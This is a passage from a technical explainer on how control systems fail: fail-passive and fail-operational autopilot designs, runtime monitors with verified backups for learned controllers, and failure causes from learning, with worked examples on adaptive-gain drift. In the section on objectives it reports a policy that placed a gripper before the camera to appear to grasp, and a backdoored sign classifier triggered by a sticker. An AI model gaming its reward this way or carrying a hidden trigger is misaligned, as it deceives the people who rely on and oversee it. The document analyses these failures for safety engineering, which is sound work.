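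"Active" has another meaning in this rule, the opposite of "latent". The FAA writes "active failure" where the European text has "evident failure". If a motor stops and the crew notice, the failure is active in this sense, although it is passive in the sense that the motor no longer moves anything.

### Software and failure rates

All these calculations depend on failures happening to parts, at rates that engineers can estimate from use or tests. Some failures outside software don't meet this condition either. The FAA exempts jammed flight controls from the general probability requirements because it considers numerical probabilities impractical for them. It also considers numerical estimates of crew mistakes unfeasible at present.

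Software fits the premise even less well. A program does not wear out, and with the same inputs and stored values it normally produces the same output. An old objection to assigning software a failure rate rests on this, as does Stengel's view in 1990 that software does not fail as such. The randomness in a program's behavior comes mainly from its inputs.

A failure rate could be assigned to a control law's mistakes from how often the inputs that trigger them occur. Suppose a law mishandles every landing in a crosswind above 20 knots. The FAA's guidance gives the probability of such a wind during take-off and landing as 1 in 100 flights, or 3 in 1,000 according to a newer study. The law would fail on roughly that share of flights or slightly fewer. But this rate depends on the weather as well as the law, so it would change if the airline moved the aircraft to a windier airport. Engineers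 who knew enough to calculate the rate would also correct the law, and they cannot calculate a rate for mistakes they have not found. The same applies to a neural network with fixed parameters.

Engineers could also test the whole program and count its failures. If it runs for N hours without failing, under conditions like those in service, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 3/N. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour, they would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

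For hardware, engineers can avoid impractically long tests by combining evidence about separate parts. If two independent channels each have a 10⁻⁵ probability of failing during a one-hour flight, the probability that both fail is 10⁻¹⁰. Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 300,000 hours of testing, which 100 units can accumulate in about four months. This calculation does not apply to two copies of the same program, because their failures are not independent.

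The standards deal with the problem by assigning software levels of rigour instead of failure rates. The FAA accepts exhaustive testing for simple systems. Complex systems may have too many possible states to identify or test, so manufacturers can use development assurance, which means defining the requirements, checking that they are complete and correct, and verifying that the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when the possible consequences are more severe. DO-178, the industry standard for aircraft software, has five levels, from A for software that could contribute to a catastrophe to E for software with no effect on safety. Software in a SIL 3 function under IEC 61508 also has to meet requirements for how engineers develop and check it, although the hardware in the same function has a numerical target.

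These levels describe the work that went into the software, not how often it fails. They also depend on what people thought to include in the requirements. If an emergency braking system fails to detect pedestrians in fog because nobody specified fog, it can still pass every check against its requirements. Road-vehicle engineers call this a functional insufficiency, since nothing in the car has broken.

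The FAA's main evidence for the approach is that airliner systems have had an acceptable safety record in service. That record reflects fail-safe design, probability targets and engineering judgement together, so it does not show how much the development rigour contributed. It also comes overwhelmingly from software that engineers wrote to meet stated requirements, so it is weak evidence for a learned control law.

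## What the system does after a failure

If an autopilot suddenly commands full nose-down, its failure mode is a runaway. What happens next depends on the system around it. A monitor may disconnect the autopilot, a second autopilot may take over, or the aircraft may dive because the designers made no provision for the failure. Engineers describe these responses with terms that begin with "fail-".

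| Term | What the system does after the failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | stops its function and goes to a condition without unreasonable risk | a boiler shuts off its gas |
| Fail-silent | produces no output | a computer that detects its own error stops sending messages |
| Fail-passive | disengages without upsetting the plant | an autopilot disconnects and leaves the aircraft in trim |
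| Fail-degraded | carries on with reduced performance | a car engine runs at low power in "limp home" mode |
| Fail-operational | carries on with its full task | a second autopilot completes the landing |

A fail-passive system can still suffer active failures, but its design turns them into disconnections. Usage varies between fields. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-passive if its output can only get stuck, and fail-safe if all its failures have minor consequences. An elevator command that freezes during a hard manoeuvre would fit their meaning of fail-passive but not the table's, because the frozen command can upset the aircraft.

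### Automatic landing

Aviation regulators have precise definitions for automatic landing. Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.101 Applicability* (2022), part of the European certification rules for operations in poor visibility, a landing system is fail-passive if a failure causes no significant change in trim, flight path or attitude, but the system does not complete the landing. The pilot then takes control. A system is fail-operational if its remaining parts can complete the approach, the flare (raising the nose just before touchdown) and the landing. EASA lists four typical arrangements:

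| Arrangement | Property | If one autopilot runs away |
|---|---|---|
| One autopilot with automatic monitors | fail-passive | the monitors disconnect it and the pilot takes over |
| Two autopilots with automatic comparison | fail-passive | the two disagree, both disconnect and the pilot takes over |
| Two autopilots, each with its own monitors | fail-operational | the monitors disconnect the faulty one and the other lands |
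| Three autopilots | fail-operational | the two that agree carry on without the third |

Suppose autopilot A drives the elevator, and autopilot B computes the same command for comparison. A fails and moves the elevator at 10 degrees per second, while B's command doesn't change. A comparator disconnects both autopilots once their commands have differed by more than 1 degree for 0.1 seconds. This happens 0.2 seconds after the failure, when the elevator is 2 degrees out of place. The pilot has to correct a small upset instead of a dive. But if A's command is wrong by a constant 0.9 degrees, the comparator never disconnects them.

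Under EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), a fail-passive system must detect and neutralise a failure before it significantly affects the trim, flight path or attitude, unless the failure is extremely remote.

Comparing two autopilots prevents runaways but makes disconnections more common. If each autopilot has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing late in the approach, the pair disconnects in about 2 of 10,000 approaches. This is within the limit set by EASA, which allows a fail-passive system to lose automatic control below the decision height in 1 of 1,000 approaches. The decision height is the height at which the pilot must abandon the landing unless enough of the runway or its lights is visible. Three autopilots lose the ability to land only if two of them fail, which would happen in about 3 of 100 million approaches if the failures were independent. EASA requires special precautions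 against redundant parts disengaging at the same time.

For decision heights below 15 m, the landing system has to be fail-operational. An airliner flying at 70 m/s down a 3-degree glide path descends 3.7 m every second, so a pilot who suddenly had to take over in fog at 15 m would have only about four seconds before reaching the ground.

A fail-operational system becomes fail-passive after its first failure. Manufacturers therefore set an alert height, which must be at least 30 m and should not normally exceed 90 m. If a redundant part fails above the alert height, the crew abandon the approach or revert to a higher decision height. If it fails below the alert height, they ignore the failure and land, since a second failure in the few remaining seconds is unlikely.

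### A common vocabulary for cars

*A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems* (Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues, 2022) found that car engineers often used terms such as "fail-operational" without defining them, and that the existing definitions conflicted. Some researchers called a system fail-operational if it continued to work normally after a fault. Others required it to keep working only until it reached some defined state, and several of them accepted reduced performance until then. Two suppliers could therefore both promise "fail-operational" steering but deliver systems that behave very differently after a fault.

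Stolte and colleagues use four criteria: whether the system has a fault, whether it can maintain a safe state, whether it still provides its specified function, and whether its performance is at least nominal. Nominal performance is what engineers expect from a system without faults. The criteria give five core terms:

| Term | Fault present | Safe state | Function provided | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
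| Operational | no | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-operational | yes | yes | yes | nominal or better |
| Fail-degraded | yes | yes | yes | below nominal |
| Fail-safe | yes | yes | no | not applicable |
| Fail-unsafe | yes | no | either | not applicable |

One of their examples is a steer-by-wire system, in which two electric motors move the steering rack. Motor A develops a fault, and a protective mechanism stops it from producing torque. Motor A is then fail-safe, but the classification of the whole steering system depends on motor B. Suppose the car needs 100 units of torque. If motor B can supply all 100, the steering is fail-operational, even if the two motors together could previously supply 200. If motor B can supply only 60 and the car can still drive safely, perhaps more slowly, the steering is fail-degraded. If 60 is too little to steer safely and the car has no other way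 to reach a safe state, the steering is fail-unsafe.

This removes the main ambiguity in "fail-operational", because reduced performance now has its own term. Stolte and colleagues also drop "fail-silent", partly because researchers did not clearly distinguish it from "fail-safe". They add that true silence is hard to imagine in a system that should always be active, because missing output also carries information.

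Each label applies to a particular combination of faults. The steering could be fail-operational if one motor fails and fail-unsafe if both do. To label the whole system, engineers would have to know every possible combination, which Stolte and colleagues admit is difficult. They had not tested the taxonomy in the development of a production vehicle, and they question whether engineers can divide a complex system's faults into neat combinations. They also assume in their definitions that the specification is adequate, so a learned policy that drives badly although nothing is broken falls outside the taxonomy unless engineers count gaps in its training as faults.

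### When switching off is not safe

Stolte and colleagues define a safe state as one in which a system does not pose an unreasonable risk. ISO 26262 instead describes it as an operating mode after a failure, which could be "system off". But the computer can be off while the object it controls is in danger. Computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, whom Stolte and colleagues cite, treats the safe state as a condition of the controlled object rather than of the computer.

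| Plant | If the controller switches off | A safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Boiler | the water cools | burner off |
| Car on a motorway | it rolls on without steering or braking | stationary, away from traffic |
| Robot arm holding a load | the arm drops unless it has brakes | brakes on |
| Walking robot | it falls | sitting or lying down |
| Unstable aircraft | it soon goes out of control | on the ground |

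For the last two plants, the controller has to keep working until the plant reaches the safer state. A walking robot needs to balance while it sits down, and an aircraft has to fly to a runway. As in the earlier runaway example, cutting the command may only delay the accident.

In the car industry, a "minimal risk condition" is the condition an automated vehicle should reach when it cannot complete a trip. Stolte and colleagues point out that the risk in this condition may still be unacceptable, for example if the car has stopped where others cannot easily avoid it. Safety also depends on other road users, who may have to adapt to a vehicle that pulls over.

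When a fail-passive landing system disconnects, the disconnection could count as fail-safe in Stolte and colleagues' scheme if a capable pilot is on board to take over. On an aircraft without a pilot or a second controller, the same disconnection would be fail-unsafe.

### A backup for an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance is a way to use a controller that engineers cannot fully verify. A monitor lets this controller run while a verified backup could still keep the plant safe, and switches to the backup before it loses that ability. The best-known version, the Simplex architecture, combines a high-performance controller, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that chooses between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally proposed Simplex for testing new controllers and updating controllers while a system was running. They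 now also use it with deep learning.

The backup does not need to do everything the main controller can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as a deliberate trade of capability for predictable behaviour that engineers can analyse. A delivery robot's backup might follow the planned path slowly, which makes the robot as a whole fail-degraded, or just stop, which makes it fail-safe.

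The approach also shifts some of the burden of proof from the complicated controller to the monitor and backup. Peterson, DeVore and colleagues studied it for NASA and the FAA in *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (2020). Their case study included automatic landing of a hypothetical electric vertical-takeoff aircraft.

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built for a delivery robot that follows a path along a pavement about 2 m wide. A policy trained by reinforcement learning normally drives the robot, at up to 1 m/s. The backup is a conventional method that steers towards a point further along the path.

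Jäger and colleagues first look for the backup's region of attraction, the set of states from which it will return the robot to stable motion. A robot can hit something before it settles onto its path, so they exclude states more than 1 m from the path. At each step, the monitor predicts where the policy's next command would take the robot. If the predicted state is outside the remaining region, the backup takes over.

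The backup then keeps control for a minimum period, called the dwell time. Without it, the two controllers could alternate so quickly that they made the robot unstable, even if each would keep it stable by itself. A dwell time does not fix a permanent fault. If the main controller is stuck at full command, it will drive the robot back to the boundary each time it regains control. Some definitions of "fail-safe" therefore require the system to stay in its safe state until a further event, such as an external reset.

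### When the monitor has to switch

The unstable plant from the earlier sections, x' = x + u, shows where the boundary must be. As before, |x| must stay below 2, but now suppose the actuator can only deliver commands between −1.5 and 1.5. The backup applies u = −3x, limited to that range.

At x = 1.5, the plant moves away from its target as fast as the largest command can pull it back. Beyond this point of no return, no controller can stop the plant from reaching the limit at x = 2. If the main controller fails when x is 0.1 and holds the command at u = 1.5, the plant passes 1.5 after 0.63 seconds and reaches 2 after 0.78 seconds. A monitor that switched controllers at x = 1.9 would act before the plant reached the limit, but too late to prevent it.

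Switching also takes time. If the backup takes effect d seconds after x crosses the boundary b, a runaway will by then have taken the plant to (b + 1.5)eᵈ − 1.5. This has to be less than 1.5, so

b < 3e⁻ᵈ − 1.5.

| Delay before the backup acts | The boundary must be below |
|---|---|
| none | 1.50 |
| 0.1 s | 1.21 |
| 0.2 s | 0.96 |
| 0.5 s | 0.32 |
| 0.69 s or more | no boundary works |

In the last row, a runaway that begins at x = 0 passes the point of no return before the backup can act. The two seconds the Berlin researchers allowed for a pilot to respond would be far too long for this plant.

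The boundary needs a further margin for disturbances. A steady push of 0.1 away from the target lowers the point of no return to 1.4. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, this push means the boundary has to be below 0.86 instead of 0.96.

The monitor does not have to identify why the controller is misbehaving, because a reversed law, a broken chip and a badly trained policy all have to take the plant across the boundary before they can push it past the limit. The drawback is that the monitor may also interrupt a healthy controller. If a gust pushes x to 1.1 and the controller already commands −1.5, the same command the backup would give, a monitor that checks only x would still switch. Jäger and colleagues' monitor reduces this problem by also checking the proposed command. Such a check is sound only if the monitor can reject the next command before it takes effect.

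Changing one part of the system affects the others. If engineers retrain the policy to move faster, or install a slower computer, the old boundary may no longer leave enough time to recover. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore calls for checking detection errors, response delays and the feasibility of recovery together whenever the policy, monitor or backup changes.

### How much the backup covers

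A common objection to runtime assurance is that the backup controller may recover from too few states, so the monitor has to hold back the better-performing main controller much of the time. This is partly because engineers seldom know exactly which states the backup can recover from. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of this recoverable region as a constraint on safe switching. Cautious estimates of the region are safe but leave fewer states in which the main controller may operate.

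*Learning When to Act* (2026) uses one such cautious rule. It sets the boundary below the angle at which the backup would need the largest available command, so the backup always has some control authority in reserve. In the example, the backup reaches its largest command at |x| = 0.5, so the same rule would restrict the main controller to less than a third of the range from which the plant can recover.

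Another approach is to simulate the backup from the current state and check whether it reaches a small region already known to be safe. Suppose that region is |x| ≤ 0.5. Simulating one second ahead can confirm recovery from |x| of up to 1.13. This limit rises to 1.36 with two seconds and 1.45 with three, but longer simulations take more computation.

In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) use this approach and train the backup by reinforcement learning. The learned part only has to steer the plant into the small safe region, where a verified linear controller takes over. They do not have to verify the learned part in advance, because the simulation shows whether it would succeed from the current state. Hand-designed backups can typically recover from only a small part of the states where recovery is possible. In tests on lane keeping and drone flight,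 the learned backups could recover from substantially more states than the hand-designed ones.

Poor coverage is partly due to simple backups, and a better backup can improve it considerably. However, the guarantee assumes that the simulation uses the plant's true dynamics and that those dynamics are not random. If a real drone carries an unexpected load, the simulation may predict a recovery that the drone cannot achieve.

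A system with a backup can still perform well. Jäger and colleagues report that in simulation, their robot stayed safe and did about as well as state-of-the-art path-tracking methods.

*Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) counted interventions by a related mechanism, a shield that changes or replaces individual commands. The researchers ran it 200 times on each of 12 test cases, and it intervened between 241 and 5,789 times per case, or roughly 1 to 29 times per run. In every case, the average reward was 0.3% to 13% lower than for a neural controller that the researchers had repaired instead of shielding. All the repaired controllers' runs succeeded, while with the shield the success rate fell to 97% in one case and 99% in another. The comparison favours the researchers' own repair method, and the losses were mostly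 small, but the shield intervened often enough to show that it can become a regular part of the controller instead of an emergency measure.

Too much intervention can also reduce safety. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) tested filters on a learned policy that keeps small drones apart when satellite navigation is unreliable. One filter corrected the policy's commands by looking a single step ahead. At an aggressive setting, it disrupted the policy's learned multi-step avoidance manoeuvres and was less safe than using no filter. Another filter gave the policy a worst-case estimate of its observations without correcting its commands, so the policy could still use those manoeuvres.

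In all these designs, the monitor also needs the plant's state. In the example, it can measure x directly. In the car with a learned lane estimate, a monitor and backup that used the same estimate would fail along with the main controller. They would need a separate measurement of the car's position, or a warning that the camera images were unlike those in training, though such a warning is difficult to make reliable.

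## Causes of failure that come from learning

The monitors in the last section can hand over to a backup whatever the cause of the failure, but engineers need to know the cause to correct the controller. If a learned policy steers a car off the road in fog, they might need recordings of driving in fog, a better simulator or a different reward, and choosing the wrong fix would leave the car as dangerous as before.

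Most causes that come from learning are systematic, because every copy of the policy shares them. They can lie in the training data, the simulator, or the objective, which is the quantity that training optimizes, such as the reward in reinforcement learning. A controller that keeps adjusting itself after release can also go wrong gradually, even if it was sound at first.

### Training data and simulators

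Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in training and those in use. Suppose a network misjudges 1% of clear images and 20% of foggy ones. If 1% of the images are foggy, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 1% + 0.01 × 20%, or about 1.2%. In a region where 10% are foggy, the same network has an error rate of 2.9%.

Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, tested a vision-language-action driving model on 1,996 real driving clips. They altered the images in seven ways, such as by changing the brightness or adding fog, rain or blur. The action that the model named in its written reasoning changed in 10% of cases with motion blur and 21% of cases with altered brightness. A changed action may still be safe, but the clips were recordings, so a bad action could not take the car into even less familiar situations, as it might on a road. In *RL-STPA*,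 a simulated delivery drone's mistakes did affect the situations it faced next, and the drone failed more often as the wind rose.

A gap in coverage is a condition that is part of the intended use but is missing, or nearly missing, from the training data. UL Solutions, a certification company, gives the example of a type of animal absent from the training images. If such an animal walks onto the road, the network may miss it or mistake it for something else.

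Recordings of skilled operators tend to lack data from the situations where it matters most, because a good operator rarely lets the plant get into trouble. Suppose an operator controls the unstable plant from the earlier sections, x' = x + u with a limit at |x| = 2, by applying u = −3x, and |x| never exceeds 0.3 in the recording. A network copies these commands perfectly, so its squared error on the recording is zero. Outside the recorded range, it applies the nearest command it has learned, which is −0.9 when x is above 0.3 and 0.9 when x is below −0.3. From x = 0.8, a command of −0.9 is still enough to bring the plant back. From x = 1, x' = x − 0.9 is positive, so x grows and reaches the limit after 2.4 seconds.

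Distribution shift and gaps in the training data overlap. If a manufacturer trains a car for Australia without images of kangaroos, the data have a gap. If it trains the car for Germany and later exports it to Australia, the distribution has shifted. More images of kangaroos would help in both cases, but the training team made the mistake in the first case, and whoever approved the export made it in the second.

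A simulator can also model the physics incorrectly. Suppose commands take effect at once in the simulator, and the reward favours quick corrections. On the plant above, a higher gain always makes deviations die out faster, so training might produce u = −10x. If each command reaches the real plant 0.2 seconds late, any gain above about 7.2 causes growing swings, as an earlier section explained. More training in the same simulator would not help, because the simulator rewards the high gain. To reduce this problem, engineers often vary delays, masses and friction at random during training. This makes the policy more cautious, because it has to suit the worst delay in the range, and it helps only if the engineers vary the quantity that the simulator gets wrong.

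This problem also occurs without learning, as the AW609 accident shows. With learning, however, the simulator directly shapes the control law instead of mainly serving to check it.

An adversary can deliberately choose a learned system's inputs, either in use or during training. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack during training on a classifier for American street signs. Researchers trained it to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs only when they had a special sticker on them. Without the sticker it worked normally, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the change. Attacks also undermine the probability estimates that engineers use elsewhere, because an adversary can supply every day an input that would occur by chance once in a billion hours.

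### A wrong reward and a wrong goal

The other causes lie in the training objective. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, point out that an object detector's requirement is fairly simple to state, usually as a limit on its error rate. For a learned controller, engineers have to translate the safety and performance requirements into reward signals, which can fail to capture them fully.

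A reward is misspecified if a policy can score well without doing the task. In an experiment OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017, people watched short videos of a simulated robot and judged which behaviour looked better. The reward was learned from their judgements. One policy that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to place the gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

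Omissions are a common form of the same mistake. Siva Kumar and colleagues repeat a well-known hypothetical case in which a robot has to move a box across a room and a vase of water is in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock over the vase. A penalty for breaking vases would protect the vase but not other objects in the room, such as a lamp.

A policy can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. This happens if two things always coincide in training and the policy comes to depend on the one the designers did not care about. In the standard demonstration, published in 2022, Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to play CoinRun, a simulated running and jumping game. They rewarded the policy for reaching a coin that was always at the far end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the policy often ran past it to the end, still avoiding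 the obstacles on the way.

Engineers can tell whether a failure comes from a faulty reward or from too little variety in training by scoring the bad behaviour with the reward they used in training. The gripper in front of the camera would score well, so the reward needs to change. The training levels need more variety in the case of the runner that misses the coin, because the reward was fine and would give that behaviour a low score.

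The runner's mistake also comes from a gap in coverage, since no training level had a coin in the middle. It should have its own class because the policy stays competent. The imitation policy above pushes too weakly once the plant leaves the recorded range, and a monitor could detect the plant going out of control. That kind of monitor would have very little to detect if a policy steered smoothly to the wrong place.

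### Names for these causes in the road-vehicle standards

ISO (2022) gave car engineers a vocabulary for such causes in ISO 21448, a standard on the "safety of the intended functionality". The older ISO 26262 covers faults that make a system deviate from its intended function, on the assumption that the function itself is safe. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without such faults.

The central term, functional insufficiency, covers both insufficient specification and insufficient performance. A triggering condition is anything in the driving scenario that activates the insufficiency. If a car steers off the road in fog, the fog is the triggering condition. The specification was insufficient if it didn't require the car to cope with fog. If it did, but the network wasn't good enough to meet the requirement, the performance was insufficient.

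An insufficiency in one component leads to an "output insufficiency", such as a missed lane marking. Such an output insufficiency may cause hazardous vehicle behaviour alone or only in combination with others. ISO's example is a motorway assistant that steers the car while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. One triggering condition makes the car follow a wrong path, and another stops the camera from detecting an inattentive driver. Harm requires both conditions and an inattentive driver.

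ISO says these causes are particularly relevant in machine learning. It acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could count as systematic faults, but treats them separately because engineers need different measures against them, such as searching for unknown triggering conditions in long road tests.

ISO 21448 is for functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings, so it doesn't cover some learned controllers, such as an engine control unit that uses AI to optimize its performance. Such a unit does fall under ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024). Under this specification, engineers handle malfunctions of an AI system with adapted parts of ISO 26262, and functional insufficiencies with an extended version of ISO 21448. In *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles*, a 2025 case study of a learned battery-charge estimator, the first step is to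 decide which parts of the system still belong under ISO 26262 alone.

In ISO/PAS 8800's chain of causes, quoted by Priyadershi and colleagues, an AI triggering condition activates a fault or a functional insufficiency, causing an "AI error" that can spread through the AI system. The order resembles the sequence of fault, error and failure in Avižienis and colleagues' scheme. A flipped bit in a network's stored parameters and a gap in its training data have different places in the chain, but both might lead to the same AI error, such as estimating that a lorry 30 m away is 60 m away.

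The specification is also more explicit about learning. ISO's August 2024 draft had separate headings for data outside the training distribution, distributional shift and "alignment of intention". The last sounds closest to mistakes in the objective.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 as the most comprehensive guidance on the risks of machine learning, but concludes that existing standards do not fully cover the limitations of neural networks. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) argues that engineers can apply ISO/PAS 8800 only after converting the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into testable targets for the AI component, and that they have no such targets for Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions and ask the driver to take over when necessary. ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision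 in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026, so both may change soon.

Identifying the cause of a particular failure after an incident is harder than naming possible causes. In one of Priyadershi and colleagues' test cases, altered brightness caused a failure without any warning, but SHAP, a popular method for ranking the factors that influence a model's output, ranked brightness eighth. The researchers also tried to train a model to diagnose failures from signals further along in the system. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 30.8% for always guessing the most common answer. They tested only one driving model, and they want to promote causal methods over rankings like SHAP's. But their own causal model linked only three of the seven image alterations to changes in the car's path, while a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips showed an effect for all seven.

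### Classifying by motive or by mechanism

In 2019, Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft and Harvard divided machine-learning failures by whether an attacker intended them. They listed eleven kinds of attack and six kinds of unintentional failure. They call these failure modes, although most are causes in the sense used here. They wrote for lawyers and policymakers as well as engineers, and Microsoft added the scheme to its development process.

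The list of attacks is too long for controllers, because only seven of the eleven can change what a controller does. The other four only extract information, such as the training data or a copy of the model. The list of unintentional failures mixes reasons why a policy misbehaves, such as reward hacking, with reasons why nobody noticed, such as incomplete testing.

Sorting failures by motive helps decide who should respond, since an attack is a matter for a security team and perhaps the police, but it is less useful for understanding the controller. Siva Kumar and colleagues mention that a stop sign is more likely to be missing because the wind knocked it down than because of a sophisticated attack on the image. Whether the wind or a thief removes the sign, the camera records the same empty post-hole, the car makes the same mistake, and a map that includes stop signs would help.

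*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) describes how these failures develop, building on the work of Avižienis and colleagues. Limited training data, an unsuitable network structure or a change in the environment leaves the model with an insufficiency. When a particular input exposes this insufficiency, the model gives a wrong output. The system fails only if no later processing step catches the error and the error can lead to an unsafe action.

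The last step depends on how many errors there are and how they are distributed. If a detector misses a pedestrian in 5% of images and each miss is independent, it will miss the pedestrian in five consecutive images about three times in ten million, and a filter that stores recent detections would be almost enough. But a pedestrian in a dark coat looks much the same from one image to the next, so the misses come in runs. Burton warns that consecutive errors are harder to catch.

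Burton also matches countermeasures to causes. In his example of a pedestrian detector, when distributional shift causes false detections, engineers can respond only during operation, by recognising that an input is unlike the training data. If the detector misses pedestrians because the specification is incomplete, they can balance the training set and compare the camera with other sensors. His classification has no separate branch for attacks, and treats both deliberate manipulation and sensor noise as tests of robustness, the ability to tolerate small changes in the input.

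Ideally, the output would satisfy a guarantee G for every input that satisfies the assumptions A about the environment. Since nobody can check every input, Burton requires only that P(G | A) ≥ AC, where AC is the acceptance criterion. With a criterion of 98%, the network in the fog example would pass in the first region and fail in the second.

The table compares how the schemes classify each cause. ISO does not classify all of these causes, so most of the last column is interpretation.

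| Cause | Siva Kumar and colleagues | Burton | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution shift | unintentional: distributional shifts, common corruption | distributional shift | performance insufficiency |
| Gap in coverage | no exact match; incomplete testing is closest | incomplete specification, leading to poor generalization | insufficiency of specification or performance |
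| Simulator differs from reality | no exact match; incomplete testing is closest | not covered separately | insufficiency of specification or performance |
| Inputs chosen by an adversary | intentional | lack of robustness | outside ISO 21448, which leaves attacks to ISO/SAE 21434 |
| Misspecified reward | unintentional: reward hacking, side effects | not covered | insufficiency of specification |
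| Wrong goal from a correct reward | not covered | poor generalization | performance insufficiency |

Burton developed his model for networks that learn from labelled examples, so it does not cover rewards, though he expects others can extend it to reinforcement learning. His approach is the more useful of the two for an engineer who has to repair a controller, because the engineer can intervene at each link in the chain. In 2022 he recommended that the standards then in preparation refer to a causal model, and ISO/PAS 8800 now has one.

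### Controllers that keep adjusting

The causes above are all present at release, but a controller that keeps learning can acquire new ones. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) lists continuous learning as one of eleven layers, with failures such as harmful feedback loops and retraining on biased data. Even a controller with a single adjustable number can fail in this way.

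Let y be the plant's deviation from its target, with

y' = ay + v + d.

Here a determines how quickly the plant runs away if left alone, d is a constant push such as a steady wind, and v is what the actuators deliver. The designer does not know a. The controller therefore commands −ky and adjusts its gain k according to

k' = gy².

The idea is that a persistent error means the gain is too low, so k keeps rising until the error is gone.

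If there is no push and the actuators respond instantly, the idea provably works. The proof uses V = y²/2 + (k − m)²/(2g), where m is any number greater than a. Then V' = −(m − a)y², which is never positive, so V never grows, and y and k stay bounded. Once k exceeds a, the error shrinks to zero and k stops rising.

A constant push prevents the error from reaching zero. If k changes slowly, y stays close to the value at which the push and the controller balance, y = d/(k − a). Inserting this into the rule for the gain gives

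k' = gd²/(k − a)².

Multiplying by (k − a)² and integrating gives (k − a)³ = 3gd²t, apart from a constant that soon stops mattering. The gain therefore rises roughly as

k ≈ a + (3gd²t)^(1/3),

more and more slowly, but without end.

With perfect actuators, that would do no harm. Suppose instead that the command passes through two actuator lags of 0.05 seconds each, which smooth it and delay it. The characteristic equation, which determines whether deviations die out, is then (s − a)(1 + 0.05s)² + k = 0. For a = 1, it becomes

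0.0025s³ + 0.0975s² + 0.9s + (k − 1) = 0.

By the Routh criterion, a standard test for such equations, the loop is stable as long as k is greater than 1 and 0.0975 × 0.9 > 0.0025(k − 1), which gives an upper limit of k ≈ 36. With d = 1 and g = 10, the gain reaches this limit after 35.1³/30 ≈ 1,441 seconds, or about 24 minutes.

| Time | Gain k | Error y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 7.7 | 0.15 |
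| 1 minute | 13.2 | 0.082 |
| 5 minutes | 21.8 | 0.048 |
| 10 minutes | 27.2 | 0.038 |
| 20 minutes | 34.0 | 0.030 |
| 24 minutes | 36.1 | 0.028 |

The tracking error keeps shrinking, so the controller looks best just before it fails, and a 20-minute acceptance test would end with excellent results. Once the gain k passes the limit, swings of about three cycles per second no longer die out. They grow slowly at first because k rises by only 0.008 per second, so a swing of 0.001 takes about a minute and a half to reach 0.04. By then the swings raise k as fast as the push does. Larger swings raise k faster, which in turn makes the swings grow faster.

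The delay before failure varies widely with the conditions. With half the push, the gain takes 96 minutes to reach the limit. With lags of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.05, the limit drops to about 16 and the gain reaches it in two minutes.

An investigator might easily mistake this for a random fault, because it appears after an unpredictable time and vanishes when somebody restarts the controller, which resets k to its initial value. A monitor that measured only the tracking error would raise no alarm until the swings began. Monitoring k could give earlier warning, provided somebody knew the limit.

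### Rohrs's counterexample and bursting

Charles Rohrs and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated this weakness in the early 1980s. They simulated adaptive controllers that other researchers had proved stable for simple plants. The controllers assumed a first-order plant, 2/(s + 1), but the simulated plant also had a fast, well-damped part, 229/(s² + 30s + 229). Simple feedback keeps this plant stable only up to a gain of about 17. With a constant target and a small sinusoidal disturbance in the measurement, the adaptive controllers' gains drifted slowly upward until the loop became unstable.

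Other researchers objected that the tests were unusually harsh. If the target varies enough, at frequencies the simple model describes well, the measurements contain enough information to keep the gains from drifting. But an operator who wants a steady temperature or a level flight path will not vary the target to help the controller learn.

The same lack of information can lead to bursting. During a long quiet period, the measurements hardly constrain the gains, which drift until the loop becomes unstable. The plant then oscillates violently, which gives the controller the information it needs to correct its gains. The oscillation dies down, and eventually the drift starts again. In the example above, k can only rise, so the controller cannot recover from the first burst.

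### Three remedies and their costs

Engineers have several ways to stop the drift. With a dead zone, the controller does not adjust the gain when the error is small. Leakage makes the gain decay slowly, so that only a continuing error can sustain it. Projection keeps the gain within fixed bounds. The table shows each method applied to the example.

| Remedy | Rule | Result with d = 1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
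| Dead zone | k stops changing while \|y\| is below 0.1 | k stops at 11 after about 33 seconds | an error of 0.1 remains, and the gain still drifts past the limit if the push exceeds 3.5 |
| Leakage | k' = 10y² − 0.01k | k settles at about 10.7 | an error of 0.10 remains, and k decays when there is no error |
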